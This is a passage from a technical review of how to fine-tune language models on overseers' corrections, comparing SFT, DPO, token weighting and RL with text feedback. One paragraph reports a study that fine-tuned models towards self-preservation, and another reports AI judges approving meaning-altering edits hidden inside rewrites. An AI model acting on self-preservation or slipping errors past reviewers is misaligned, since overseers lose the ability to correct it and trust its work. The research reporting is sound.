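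Kaplan and colleagues traced the forgetting to overlap between new and stored facts. After learning that a fictional city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random identifiers instead of names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. An overseer's correction about a real drug or person is much more like the Bergadena example. Training only the model's attention layers protected the old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

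Longer answers show a similar effect. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on answers to ordinary requests and varied the share of factual claims that were already in the model's knowledge. They had the model write 500 biographies and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in training | Supported claims in biographies | Refusals, out of 500 |
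|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Training on half as many unknown claims did about as much harm as training on the full amount. Some of the improvement at 100% came from the models refusing to write about obscure people, though all three training sets had the same number of refusals. The models may have learned from unknown claims to answer whether or not they know the answer.

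Becker and colleagues count only claims that are not already in the prompt. By that standard, correcting "cures migraine" to "reduced migraine days" is safe because the trial's results are in the prompt, but a correction that cites a later trial is not safe. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reduces the harm by adding a small number of known facts late in training. *PRISM* (2026) changes the loss on tokens that carry facts to control how confident the model becomes in them.

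### Manner without competence

A model can also learn an overseer's writing style without learning the ability behind it. For example, a model trained on cautious rewrites of trial summaries could learn to sound cautious in every summary without checking the trial's figures. Liang and colleagues cite work by Gudibande and colleagues in which imitation coincided with a decline in factual accuracy.

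Fine-tuning a reasoning model on a larger model's text can make it worse at the task. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 80,000 programming solutions written by OpenAI's much larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 18.75% to 8.73% on OJBench, a set of competition problems, and from 25.35% to 22.10% on LiveCodeBench-Pro.

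They then had the two models write the solutions together. The teacher supplied the substantive steps, and the student supplied the final answer and connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see". After training on these mixed texts, the student scored 25.43% and 36.69%. It could evidently learn from the teacher's steps, and much of the harm had come from the words around them. However, the training ran for up to nine epochs, compared with Joshi and colleagues' two, and lighter training on the teacher's text might have done less damage.

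*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared students of several teachers on a test of learning from material in the prompt. The best teacher, Kimi-K3, reasoned briefly. Its student wrote reasoning of about the same length but did not perform as well.

### Training less on the unlikely tokens

If the least likely tokens do the most damage, one remedy is to leave them out. Diao and colleagues masked the tokens that fell in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, meaning those where the overseer's word contradicted a firm prediction. Forgetting almost disappeared, but the model also learned the new domain poorly. They replaced the mask with a weight on each token's loss:

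$$w_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

where $H_t^{\text{top-20}}$ is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The weight is near 1 where many words are plausible and near 0 where the model strongly favours one. They call this entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT). They compared it with SFT plus a KL term and with DFT, an earlier method that weights each token by its probability. The models trained on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions from a larger model.

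| Training | Maths, 4B model | Change in general skills, 4B | Maths, 32B model | Change in general skills, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | – | 43.8 | – |
| SFT | 69.4 | −4.6 | 66.5 | −3.2 |
| SFT with KL term | 69.0 | −1.5 | 53.6 | −3.9 |
| DFT | 63.5 | −3.0 | 55.3 | −4.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | −1.0 | 65.5 | −1.1 |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the better test because it had more to learn. EAFT kept nearly all of SFT's gain there, while DFT lost about half of it. DFT gives a token at probability 0.001 a push of 0.001 and one at 0.9 a push of 0.09, whereas SFT pushes the less likely token harder.

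Good results on mathematics may not carry over to corrections. Suppose the model gives "cures" a probability of 98% and spreads the rest over twenty other words, including the overseer's "reduced". EAFT's weight on "reduced" is then about 0.05. If the overseer opens the sentence with one of twenty words to which the model gives equal probability, that word's weight is 1. The model would learn the overseer's opening word but little of the correction. Confident errors most need an overseer, but a method that preserves confident predictions will preserve those errors too. A developer who has the draft could exempt the words that changed the meaning from this weighting, but would first have to identify them.

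The loss-adaptive learning rate avoids this problem. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* bounds the forgetting in each step by the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss, so it sets the rate in inverse proportion to that square root. With average losses of 3 nats per token for the full rewrite and 1.52 for the minimal edit, the rewrite would get about 70% of the edit's learning rate. Each token, including the one that carries the correction, keeps its share of the batch's update.

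### Adding a KL term or old data

The KL term in Diao and colleagues' comparison helped the smaller model but cut the larger one's gain in mathematics by more than half. Kaplan and colleagues had better results with facts. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the task format, then used that version as the anchor for the KL term. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones.

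Their KL term puts the anchor's distribution first. In its simplest form, the best probability for each token is

$$p_v = \frac{\mathbf{1}[v=y] + \lambda\, q_v}{1+\lambda}$$

where $q_v$ is the token's probability under the anchor and $\lambda$ is the weight of the term. With $\lambda$ at 1, the value they used, a target at 0.001 can rise to about 0.5. (They also rescaled the distributions, which changes the exact figure.) This is a much looser constraint than the KL penalty in RL, and it shows how an anchor can coexist with learning a very unlikely word.

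In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply a KL term to answers the model samples itself, and balance its weight against the SFT loss. Accuracy in the new domains was 23.2% higher in relative terms than with plain SFT, and the models recovered some of their general ability. The researchers also rewrote the training answers, so it is hard to know how much the KL term contributed.

Mixing in old data reduces forgetting more directly. In a simple theoretical model, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, but that if a fifth of the data is old, the old behaviour keeps a fifth of the weight. But developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have its original training data.

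Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to reconstruct a model's original fine-tuning data. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, collected 100,000 requests that it generated, and had three models write and grade answers. They then trained on a mixture of 17% medical data and 83% general data. When the general data came from each of eight public datasets, average scores on general tests fell from 39.00 to between 35.91 and 38.81. With the reconstructed data, the average was 39.21. The type of general data evidently matters, although a very low learning rate kept most of the differences small.

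### Reinforcement learning with outside solutions

RL can also use the overseer's text directly. In the usual method, the model samples a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every sample fails, none scores above the average. LUFFY (Yan et al., 2025) adds solutions from a stronger model to the group. A correct outside solution then scores above the average, so training raises its probability even though the model would not have sampled it.

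The ordinary RL update has the same weakness as DFT on outside text, because it weights each token by its current probability $p$. LUFFY uses $p/(p+\gamma)$ instead, with a small constant $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.1, the push is 0.0098 for a token with probability 0.001 and 0.0090 for one with probability 0.9, before multiplying by the solution's advantage over the group. The two tokens therefore get about the same push, whereas SFT pushes the rare one about ten times as hard as the common one.

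For corrections, the method needs a reward that scores the overseer's version higher. Software can check the answers to mathematics problems, but a summary would need a reward model or another judge. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online training on outside text, so their finding that RL causes less forgetting may not apply to it.

### When direct SFT is enough

SFT remains the standard way to teach a new skill from examples, and the gains can be far larger than the losses. In Diao and colleagues' experiment, plain SFT raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 competition problems from 22.2% to 53.3% and lowered its general skills by 3.2 points. None of the methods designed to protect those skills had a higher average in mathematics.

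*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL post-training, describes a search agent that needed SFT before RL because, until it had seen the format for using its tools, it produced nothing well-formed enough to grade. The paper also warns that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. The model can copy the demonstrator's steps without learning why they were right. This hardly matters for a new format, because the steps are most of what there is to learn.

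Direct SFT is less likely to damage a model's other abilities when the training text is familiar to the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which comes from a different developer, on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model lost ability across a much wider range of tasks than the Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model even outperformed the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside its training domain.

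## Small edits and full rewrites compared

If direct SFT is risky because the text is unfamiliar to the model, an overseer can lower the risk by leaving most of the model's answer unchanged. A full rewrite changes more text than a minimal edit and puts it all in someone else's words. When the two give different results, the cause could be the amount of new text or its author, and few experiments vary only one of them.

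### Measuring the size of a correction

The usual measure of a correction's size is its edit distance from the draft. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a quality score for preference pairs, adds a second distance, the gap between the two texts' log-probabilities under the reference model. The two measures can rank edits differently. Moving a clause to the front of a sentence might change a dozen tokens and lower the log-probability by 2 nats, while changing "cures" to "worsens" is a single substitution that might lower it by 10.

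Neither total shows where the unlikely tokens fall. In the migraine example, SFT on the minimal edit makes a few large updates on the changed words and leaves the rest of the sentence mostly unchanged, while SFT on the full rewrite changes the wording throughout.

*Projected Distillation* (2026) compared edit size with the shift in likelihood that the edit required, over 2,249 training steps on edited solutions. The edited region accounted for 94 to 95% of the shift. Larger edits required larger shifts, but not in proportion, so edit distance can be used to rank corrections by difficulty but not to measure how much harder one is than another.

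An AI overseer's "minimal" edit may also be large. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo for minimal revisions of Llama's answers, the average edit distance was 1,108 characters, compared with 1,258 between two separate answers that Llama wrote to the same prompt. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that language models made broader edits to abstracts than people did, even when the prompt limited them to the passage a person had edited.

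### Who words the change

The overseer or the model can supply the new words, whatever the size of the change:

| | Overseer words it | Model words it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer changes | The overseer replaces "cures" | The overseer marks "cures" as overstated and the model replaces it |
| The whole answer changes | The overseer writes a new sentence | The model writes a new sentence after reading the overseer's comment or version |

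*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) fine-tuned models towards either self-preservation or concern for animal welfare, using responses whose reasoning either the model itself or a teacher had rewritten. The teacher's rewrites produced the trait more strongly than the model's own, but they also lowered accuracy on the GPQA science questions. Both effects appeared whether the model or the teacher had written the original response.

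### More or less text from the same author

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment comes close to varying only how much of the text changed. GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's drafts for one dataset, called CLAIR, and wrote new answers to the same 32,000 prompts for another. The new answers differed from the drafts by 1,607 characters on average. Llama initially gave both kinds of preferred answer a low probability, and their log-probabilities changed similarly during training. The figures below give the best checkpoint's change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard.

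| Loss | Revisions, first version | Fresh answers, first version | Revisions, later version | Fresh answers, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 | −5.00 | +5.05 | −3.10 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | −1.70 | +5.95 | −4.85 |
| SFT | +0.65 | +2.45 | +2.70 | +5.05 |

Revisions worked better than fresh answers for the two losses that compare a pair of answers, but worse for SFT. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain the first result by noting that such a loss trains the model on any difference between the two texts, and many differences between a draft and a fresh answer have nothing to do with quality. SFT never uses the draft, so those differences don't affect it. SFT may also benefit when a stronger model plans the whole answer instead of revising a weaker model's plan.

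The same reasoning appeared a year earlier in work on models that read images. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, split the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour people actually prefer, $Y_s$ is a shallow regularity such as a favourite word, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. To keep $Y_s$ and $Y_n$ small, annotators were asked to correct only the false segments of about 1,400 answers. The average answer had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. After training, the share of test answers with object errors fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The training data also included ordinary questions about images, but training on those questions alone gave 34.3%, so the improvement seems to come from the corrections.

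Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected words more weight. In place of an answer's log-probability, their version of DPO uses

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unchanged}}\log\pi(y_t) \;+\; \gamma\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{corrected}}\log\pi(y_t)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the sum of the weights and $\gamma$ is 5. If 10 of 64 words changed, their share of the total weight would rise from 16% to 48%. *TAB-PO* (2026) gives a reason to do this: after the first difference between two structured outputs, the few tokens that carry the decision contribute only a small part of DPO's gradient. In Yu and colleagues' test the benefit was slight. With the weighting, 55.5% of answers contained an error of some kind, compared with 57.5% under plain DPO. On 146 test answers that is a difference of about three, and errors about numbers became more common.

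### When the model words every revision

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, varied how much text was changed while the model did all the writing. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators, acting as overseers, marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. In 277 answers they marked 1,303 disliked passages, or 4.7 per answer. Llama then used this feedback to rewrite each answer from left to right, fixing one disliked passage at a time.

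The researchers built several kinds of training pair from this material. A ranked pair is two of Llama's answers, with the annotator's favourite marked as preferred. The other kinds pair a later version of an answer with an earlier one. For every kind except ranked pairs, the researchers ran SFT on the final versions before preference training. Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and GPT-4 compared answers to 138. The researchers summarised the results as Elo scores.

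| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the gap to the top model | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on final versions | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Draft and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Draft and final version | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Single steps, equal number | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
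| Single steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

CH-Wang and colleagues use "full rewrites" for pairs of a draft and its final version, but the final version is only the sum of the single edits, in the model's own words. The experiment therefore doesn't test an overseer's full rewrite. When the model words the text itself, the size of the edit made no clear difference. With 277 pairs each, single steps scored 8 points higher than final versions with human judges and 15 points lower with GPT-4. Even the 22-point lead of the full set of steps means winning only about 53% of comparisons, while the 169-point lead over ranked pairs means winning about 73%.

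The choice of which faults to correct seems to have mattered more. First edits and the equal-sized set of single steps each contain 277 one-passage corrections, but first edits address only the earliest fault in each answer. First edits scored 95 points lower with human judges and 167 lower with GPT-4. An overseer who always corrects only the first error would lose some of the benefit.

SFT on the final versions produced no measurable improvement, perhaps because Llama would already have written most of the text. APO-down was the best loss for the revision pairs. It lowers the probability of both versions, but lowers that of the earlier version more. The same loss had done worst on GPT-4-turbo's revisions. This difference makes sense if Llama's revisions were no better than what the model could already write after SFT, which is the case D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-down for.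 Plain DPO on the single steps could make training collapse, which CH-Wang and colleagues associate with likelihood displacement.

### The overseer's time

Marking passages took annotators little extra time. They needed 455 seconds to mark and rank a pair of answers, 9% more than the 419 seconds they needed for ranking alone. In the extra 36 seconds, they marked about ten passages and gave reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that ranking two long answers already requires careful reading, so annotators have done most of the work before they start marking. For each pair of answers, their method yields 10.4 training pairs and ranking yields one, but they warn against simply counting pairs. In their results, more than quadrupling the number of single steps added only 14 Elo points.

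These times don't include writing the replacement text, which the model did at negligible cost. Some evidence suggests that corrections from people are worth the extra time. Yu and colleagues found that 200 corrected answers reduced errors about as much as 2,200 ranked pairs, although the pairs came from another group's dataset and may also have differed in quality.

In ordinary use, overseers often change very little. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors approved, edited or rewrote each message drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. Tutors sent 74.4% of 3,617 drafts unchanged. Among the messages they changed, 17.7% differed from the draft by ten characters or fewer, and most of those edits removed emojis or adjusted style. An unchanged draft provides no preference pair for DPO, and training on only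 the smallest edits would mostly teach the model to use fewer emojis and adjust its style.

Small edits are easier to check than full rewrites. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four AI judges reviewed changes that altered the meaning of a passage, sometimes as a bare edit and sometimes inside a broader rewrite. They wrongly approved the same change 23 to 60 percentage points more often inside a rewrite. One judge, DeepSeek, rejected a bare change from "often" to "always", then approved it in a rewrite and called it minor. With a checklist, three judges approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth, Gemma, still approved 19 of 80. Where AI systems write or review corrections, a full rewrite can therefore introduce new errors that the model then learns in training.

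### Edits that fix only some of the faults

The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study rarely marked the same passages, partly because nobody had asked them to find every fault. Real users also stop editing when a text is good enough for them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model learns from such partial corrections.

Misra and colleagues took their tasks from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. A model writes summaries or emails for a simulated user whose hidden preferences depend on the source document. For example, the user wants Wikipedia pages summarized as brief bullet points and film reviews as questions and answers. Gao and colleagues kept the model fixed and put a description of the inferred preferences in its prompt, whereas Misra and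 colleagues fine-tuned the model on the user's edits.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts, and the larger Qwen3-32B simulated the user, so a different model worded the changes. One version of the user applied every preference in each edit, and another applied a random selection of them. After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, each model wrote 200 new texts for the user who applied every preference. The score for each text is the edit distance between it and the user's final version, divided by the length of the model's text.

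| Training | Summaries, complete edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, complete edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |

On summaries, SFT cut the cost by 43% after complete edits and hardly at all after partial ones. Misra and colleagues have a theorem that accounts for this. Let $q$ be the user's editing behaviour, $q\circ\pi$ the distribution of texts that results when the user edits the output of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ the best policy under the KL penalty, with edit cost as a negative reward. Suppose that from any draft the user produces the best answer with probability at least $\gamma_{\min}$. Then

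$$\|q\circ\pi - \pi^*\|_{\text{TV}} \;\le\; (1-\gamma_{\min})\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|_{\text{TV}}$$

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the model starts 0.9 away from the ideal and $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.6, the edited texts are at most 0.36 away. This upper bound rises to 0.81 if $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.1.

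SFT trains the model to imitate the edited texts. With unlimited data, the model would reproduce their distribution exactly, including any errors the overseer left unfixed. Suppose the migraine draft also says that the drug worked "in every patient", and the overseer corrects only "cures". SFT then makes "in every patient" more likely, because the phrase is part of the target text. DPO has little effect on the phrase, because it appears in both the original and the edited text.

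The corresponding bound for DPO depends on how far the policy may move from the reference model and does not contain $\gamma_{\min}$. The amount of data that guarantees a good result grows with $1/\sigma'(-V)^2$, where $V$ is twice the largest implicit reward any allowed policy can give and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. Raising the full rewrite's log-probability by 45 nats at a β of 0.1 means an implicit reward of 4.5 and a $V$ of 9. All else equal, the guarantee then requires about four million times as much data as it would for policies that barely move. DPO might need far less, since the bound gives only a sufficient amount.

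Both bounds also assume that users edit towards more probable answers:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

This condition suits small edits better than full rewrites. In the migraine example, with a β of 0.1 and a gain of one unit, the best policy still favours the false draft over the correct rewrite by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. To meet the condition, an overseer would have to be more likely, by the same factor, to change the rewrite back into the draft than to change the draft into the rewrite.

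The experiments support the theory only in part. DPO did better than SFT after partial edits to summaries, but this lead disappeared when another model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user at test time. For emails, DPO did better than SFT whether the edits were complete or partial.

DPO's worst result came from training on complete edits to summaries, where it did worse than no training. Both DPO and the combined loss tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off each text where the repetition began. The average cost can exceed 1 only if the user's final text was often longer than the model's, as it would be if the cut left little text to edit.

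The size of the edits may explain why this happened on summaries and not on emails. Without training, a user who wanted every preference met had to change summaries by about 95% of their length and emails by about half. Complete edits to summaries were close to full rewrites by another author, and DPO had also failed on GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers. Adding the SFT loss reduced the cost to 0.209.

No method was best in every setting. The combined loss did very well on summaries but was worse than DPO on emails with partial edits. Misra and colleagues also kept all three trained models and used an algorithm to choose among them based on the observed edit costs. This approach was not the best in any column, but it had the smallest worst-case shortfall.

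### Replacing one reasoning step

In mathematics a single wrong step can spoil thousands of correct tokens, so a small edit may have a large effect. Intervention training (InT) builds on single-step corrections that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for its own failed solutions by comparing them with a reference solution. Yang and colleagues found that 0.07% of attempts succeeded when the model continued from its original mistake, compared with 1.56% when it continued from the corrected step. Removing the mistake without replacing it left the rate at 0.07%, so the improvement came from the new step. When the model proposed the step without seeing the reference solution, the rate was 0.17%.

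To train on these corrections, the researchers kept the model's own text up to the mistake, discarded the rest, added the new step, and applied SFT to both the kept text and the new step. The new steps were typically under 200 tokens, while a whole attempt averaged nearly 7,000. The researchers then ran RL. For comparison, they ran the same RL after SFT on complete reference solutions, and after SFT on complete solutions that the model rewrote while seeing the reference. The averages below cover four competition tests and leave out the training problems, which the paper includes in its own average.

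| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| RL only | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| SFT on the model's own full rewrites, then RL | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| SFT on one replaced step, then RL | 25.6 | 34.9 |

The two kinds of complete solution differ mainly in who wrote them, and training on the model's own versions scored 7.5 points higher. The model also wrote the single steps, so the 6.2-point difference between the last two rows more closely reflects the effect of edit size. Only the single steps improved on RL alone, and by just 3 points. The model was already strong at mathematics and the SFT data covered only about 1,000 problems, so a weaker model might have gained more from the reference solutions.

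The ranking matches how likely each kind of text was under the starting model. InT's data had the lowest average surprise per token, followed by the model's own rewrites, then output from DeepSeek-R1, then the reference solutions. SFT on the less likely texts also left the model more uncertain about each next token. Yang and colleagues say this makes later RL too random to explore well. They caution that the correlation need not be causal.

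Another of their tests suggests that likelihood is not the whole explanation, because training on text the model wrote itself can also do harm. When they added the model's own successful continuation after the new step to the SFT data, the number of problems the fine-tuned model could solve, out of 235, fell from 202 to 111. Leaving out the text before the mistake also lowered the number, to 162, probably because the model then approached the problem differently and never reached the point where the correction applied.

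*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) also trains on a replacement at the point of failure. It suggests, but does not test, a DPO loss there, which would make the original mistake less likely as well as making the replacement more likely.

*Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026) uses no replacement text. A teacher model receives the student's wrong solution and a correct one, with instructions to copy the student's text and change only the wrong parts. The teacher assigns a probability to each token the student has already written, rather than writing the edited version, so words it would change score lower than words it would copy. The student learns where the error is without having to learn the teacher's phrasing.

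### What small edits cannot fix

Correcting a single step doesn't help if the approach is wrong. Even when a larger model proposed the replacement steps, Yang and colleagues' model failed all 32 attempts on 233 of the 334 problems. Some of those problems may have been too hard. But InT works by finding the first false step, and an attempted proof can consist entirely of true statements that don't lead to the conclusion. An overseer who sees this has to suggest a different approach.

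Small edits also can't restructure a draft, such as by turning a paragraph into the questions and answers that one of Misra and colleagues' users wanted. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, language models that edited freely could raise the weakest abstracts to about average, but they improved those abstracts less when the prompt confined them to one passage. Free editing made the strongest abstracts less coherent, so the case for a small edit is stronger when the draft is already good.

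An edit can also leave surrounding text that no longer fits. Suppose the migraine draft continued, "so patients can stop their other treatments". Changing "cures" to "reduced days with" makes the first claim true, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. SFT on the result would teach the model to write that conclusion after a modest finding. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly worry that their intermediate versions may mix styles or aims and so be worse than the draft they came from. Token probabilities can help detect these mismatches, since unchanged words that become much less probable after an edit may no longer fit.

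CH-Wang and colleagues let Llama adjust the text around a marked passage for this reason, and InT discards everything after the corrected step so that the model can continue from there. When the overseer has to replace the whole answer, the comparison between reference solutions and the model's own rewrites suggests having the model rewrite the overseer's version and training on that rewrite.

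## Having the model restate the correction

A model can read a sentence that it would almost never write. An overseer can therefore show the model the correction, ask it for a new answer, and train it on that answer instead of on the overseer's text. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt $x$ with a draft $y_0$.
2. The overseer responds with $c$, which can be a full rewrite, a minimal edit or a comment.
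3. The model sees the prompt, the draft and $c$ together, and writes a new answer $y_1$.
4. A filter checks $y_1$, for example by comparing its final answer with a known one.
5. Training makes the model more likely to give $y_1$ when it sees $x$ alone.

Having the model restate the correction makes comments usable for training, because the model turns a comment such as "overstated: reduced, not cured" into a summary. The instruction in step 3 usually tells the model not to mention the feedback, since later users won't have seen the draft.

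Each new answer has two log-probabilities, one with the overseer's rewrite in the prompt and one without it. With the rewrite, an accurate summary of the migraine trial might have a log-probability of −20, because the model has just read the finding. Training removes the rewrite from the prompt, so the relevant log-probability is the one given the original prompt alone. The figures below are again illustrative, for sentences of 25 tokens.

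| Text | Main claim | Log-probability given the prompt alone | Deviations above expectation | Keeps "reduced, not cured" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's full rewrite | "Sufferers lost fewer days to their headaches" | −75 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Partial copy | "Patients lost fewer days to migraine" | −58 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Accurate restatement | "The drug reduced the number of migraine days" | −37 | 0.9 | Yes |
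| Vague restatement | "The drug is an effective treatment for migraine" | −31 | 0.1 | No |

The accurate restatement is 7 nats less likely than the draft, while the full rewrite is 45 nats less likely. Restating can remove the about 37 nats that came from the overseer's phrasing, but not much of the rest without losing the correction. The most likely new answer in the table omits the correction.

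### Early versions

Scheurer and colleagues developed the idea in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). A model refined its own outputs in response to written feedback, and the researchers fine-tuned on the refinements. They first tested whether models could follow feedback by asking them to remove up to three specific offensive words from sentences that contained up to ten. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time, so the researchers used only those.

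Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, had the model supply the feedback as well. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and revised it. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model on the revisions but not the critiques. *Align Anything* (2024) builds on this approach but trains a separate model to write the comments, which the original model uses to revise its answers.

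### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combine revision with RL. They want a good first attempt, because users seldom supply a critique. If $x_0$ is the original prompt and $R$ the reward, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_0)}\big[R(x_0,y)\big]$$

The useful training text, however, comes from second attempts, which the model samples from a longer prompt $x_1$ that includes the draft and the critique. The textbook way to correct for this is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts:

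$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_0}{p_1}\,R(x_0,y_1)\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the revision $y_1$ given $x_0$, $p_1$ is its probability given $x_1$, and the average is over revisions that the model samples from $x_1$. The equation is exact but useless in practice. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, Song and colleagues measured an average gap of 142 nats between an answer's log-probabilities under the two prompts, which is only 0.13 nats per token but adds up over more than a thousand tokens. A revision that is 142 nats less likely without the critique gets a weight of about 10⁻⁶². Since the weights average one, almost the whole total would have to come from revisions too rare to sample.

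Exact weights would also defeat the purpose, because on average they give the same update as ordinary RL on first attempts. Limiting the weights to a narrow range still left training unstable, so Song and colleagues dropped them. Each update is then much like an SFT step on the revision, scaled by how good the revision was:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R(x_0,y_1^i)-\bar R_0\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1^i\mid x_0)$$

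Here $N$ is the number of attempts at each prompt and $\bar R_0$, the baseline, is the average reward of the first attempts. RL systems would normally subtract the average reward of the revisions. Suppose that one of eight first attempts is right and that, after the critiques, all eight revisions are. Every revision then equals the average, so the usual baseline gives no update even though the feedback worked perfectly. Subtracting $\bar R_0$ instead gives each revision a score of 0.875. If critiques raised the success rate to 95%, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain only right answers, and the usual baseline would give no update for any of them. With the first-attempt baseline, the update for a correct revision shrinks only as the first attempts improve.

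Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way, using critiques written by the much larger Qwen3-235B. They combined this with ordinary RL on both attempts and used no KL penalty. They also tried a second method, which trains the model to predict the critique when a separate prompt asks for one. So a comment can serve as a training target, provided the prompt asks for criticism. The scores below are for first attempts without feedback. They are percentages, except for the two writing tests, which use a ten-point scale.

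| Test | Before training | RL, one attempt | RL, two attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
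| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

After two-attempt RL with critiques in the prompt, the model solved 63.6% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles with the help of a critique but only 35.2% on its first attempt. Also training it on the revisions raised the first-attempt score to 80.2%. Fine-tuning only on correct revisions, much as Scheurer and colleagues had done, worked less well, as did replacing the critique with a sentence on whether the answer was right.

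The largest gains came on puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. On MATH500, training on revisions beat one-attempt RL by only 2 to 4 points. One-attempt RL also had no access to the larger model's critiques, so the comparison partly measures the value of that extra information.

### Rewriting demonstrations before fine-tuning

The same idea applies when the overseer supplies a complete answer and there is no draft. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat each training prompt with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response using that answer as a guide. For mathematics, they kept the response if its final answer matched the reference, and otherwise used the reference answer. They then ran ordinary SFT.

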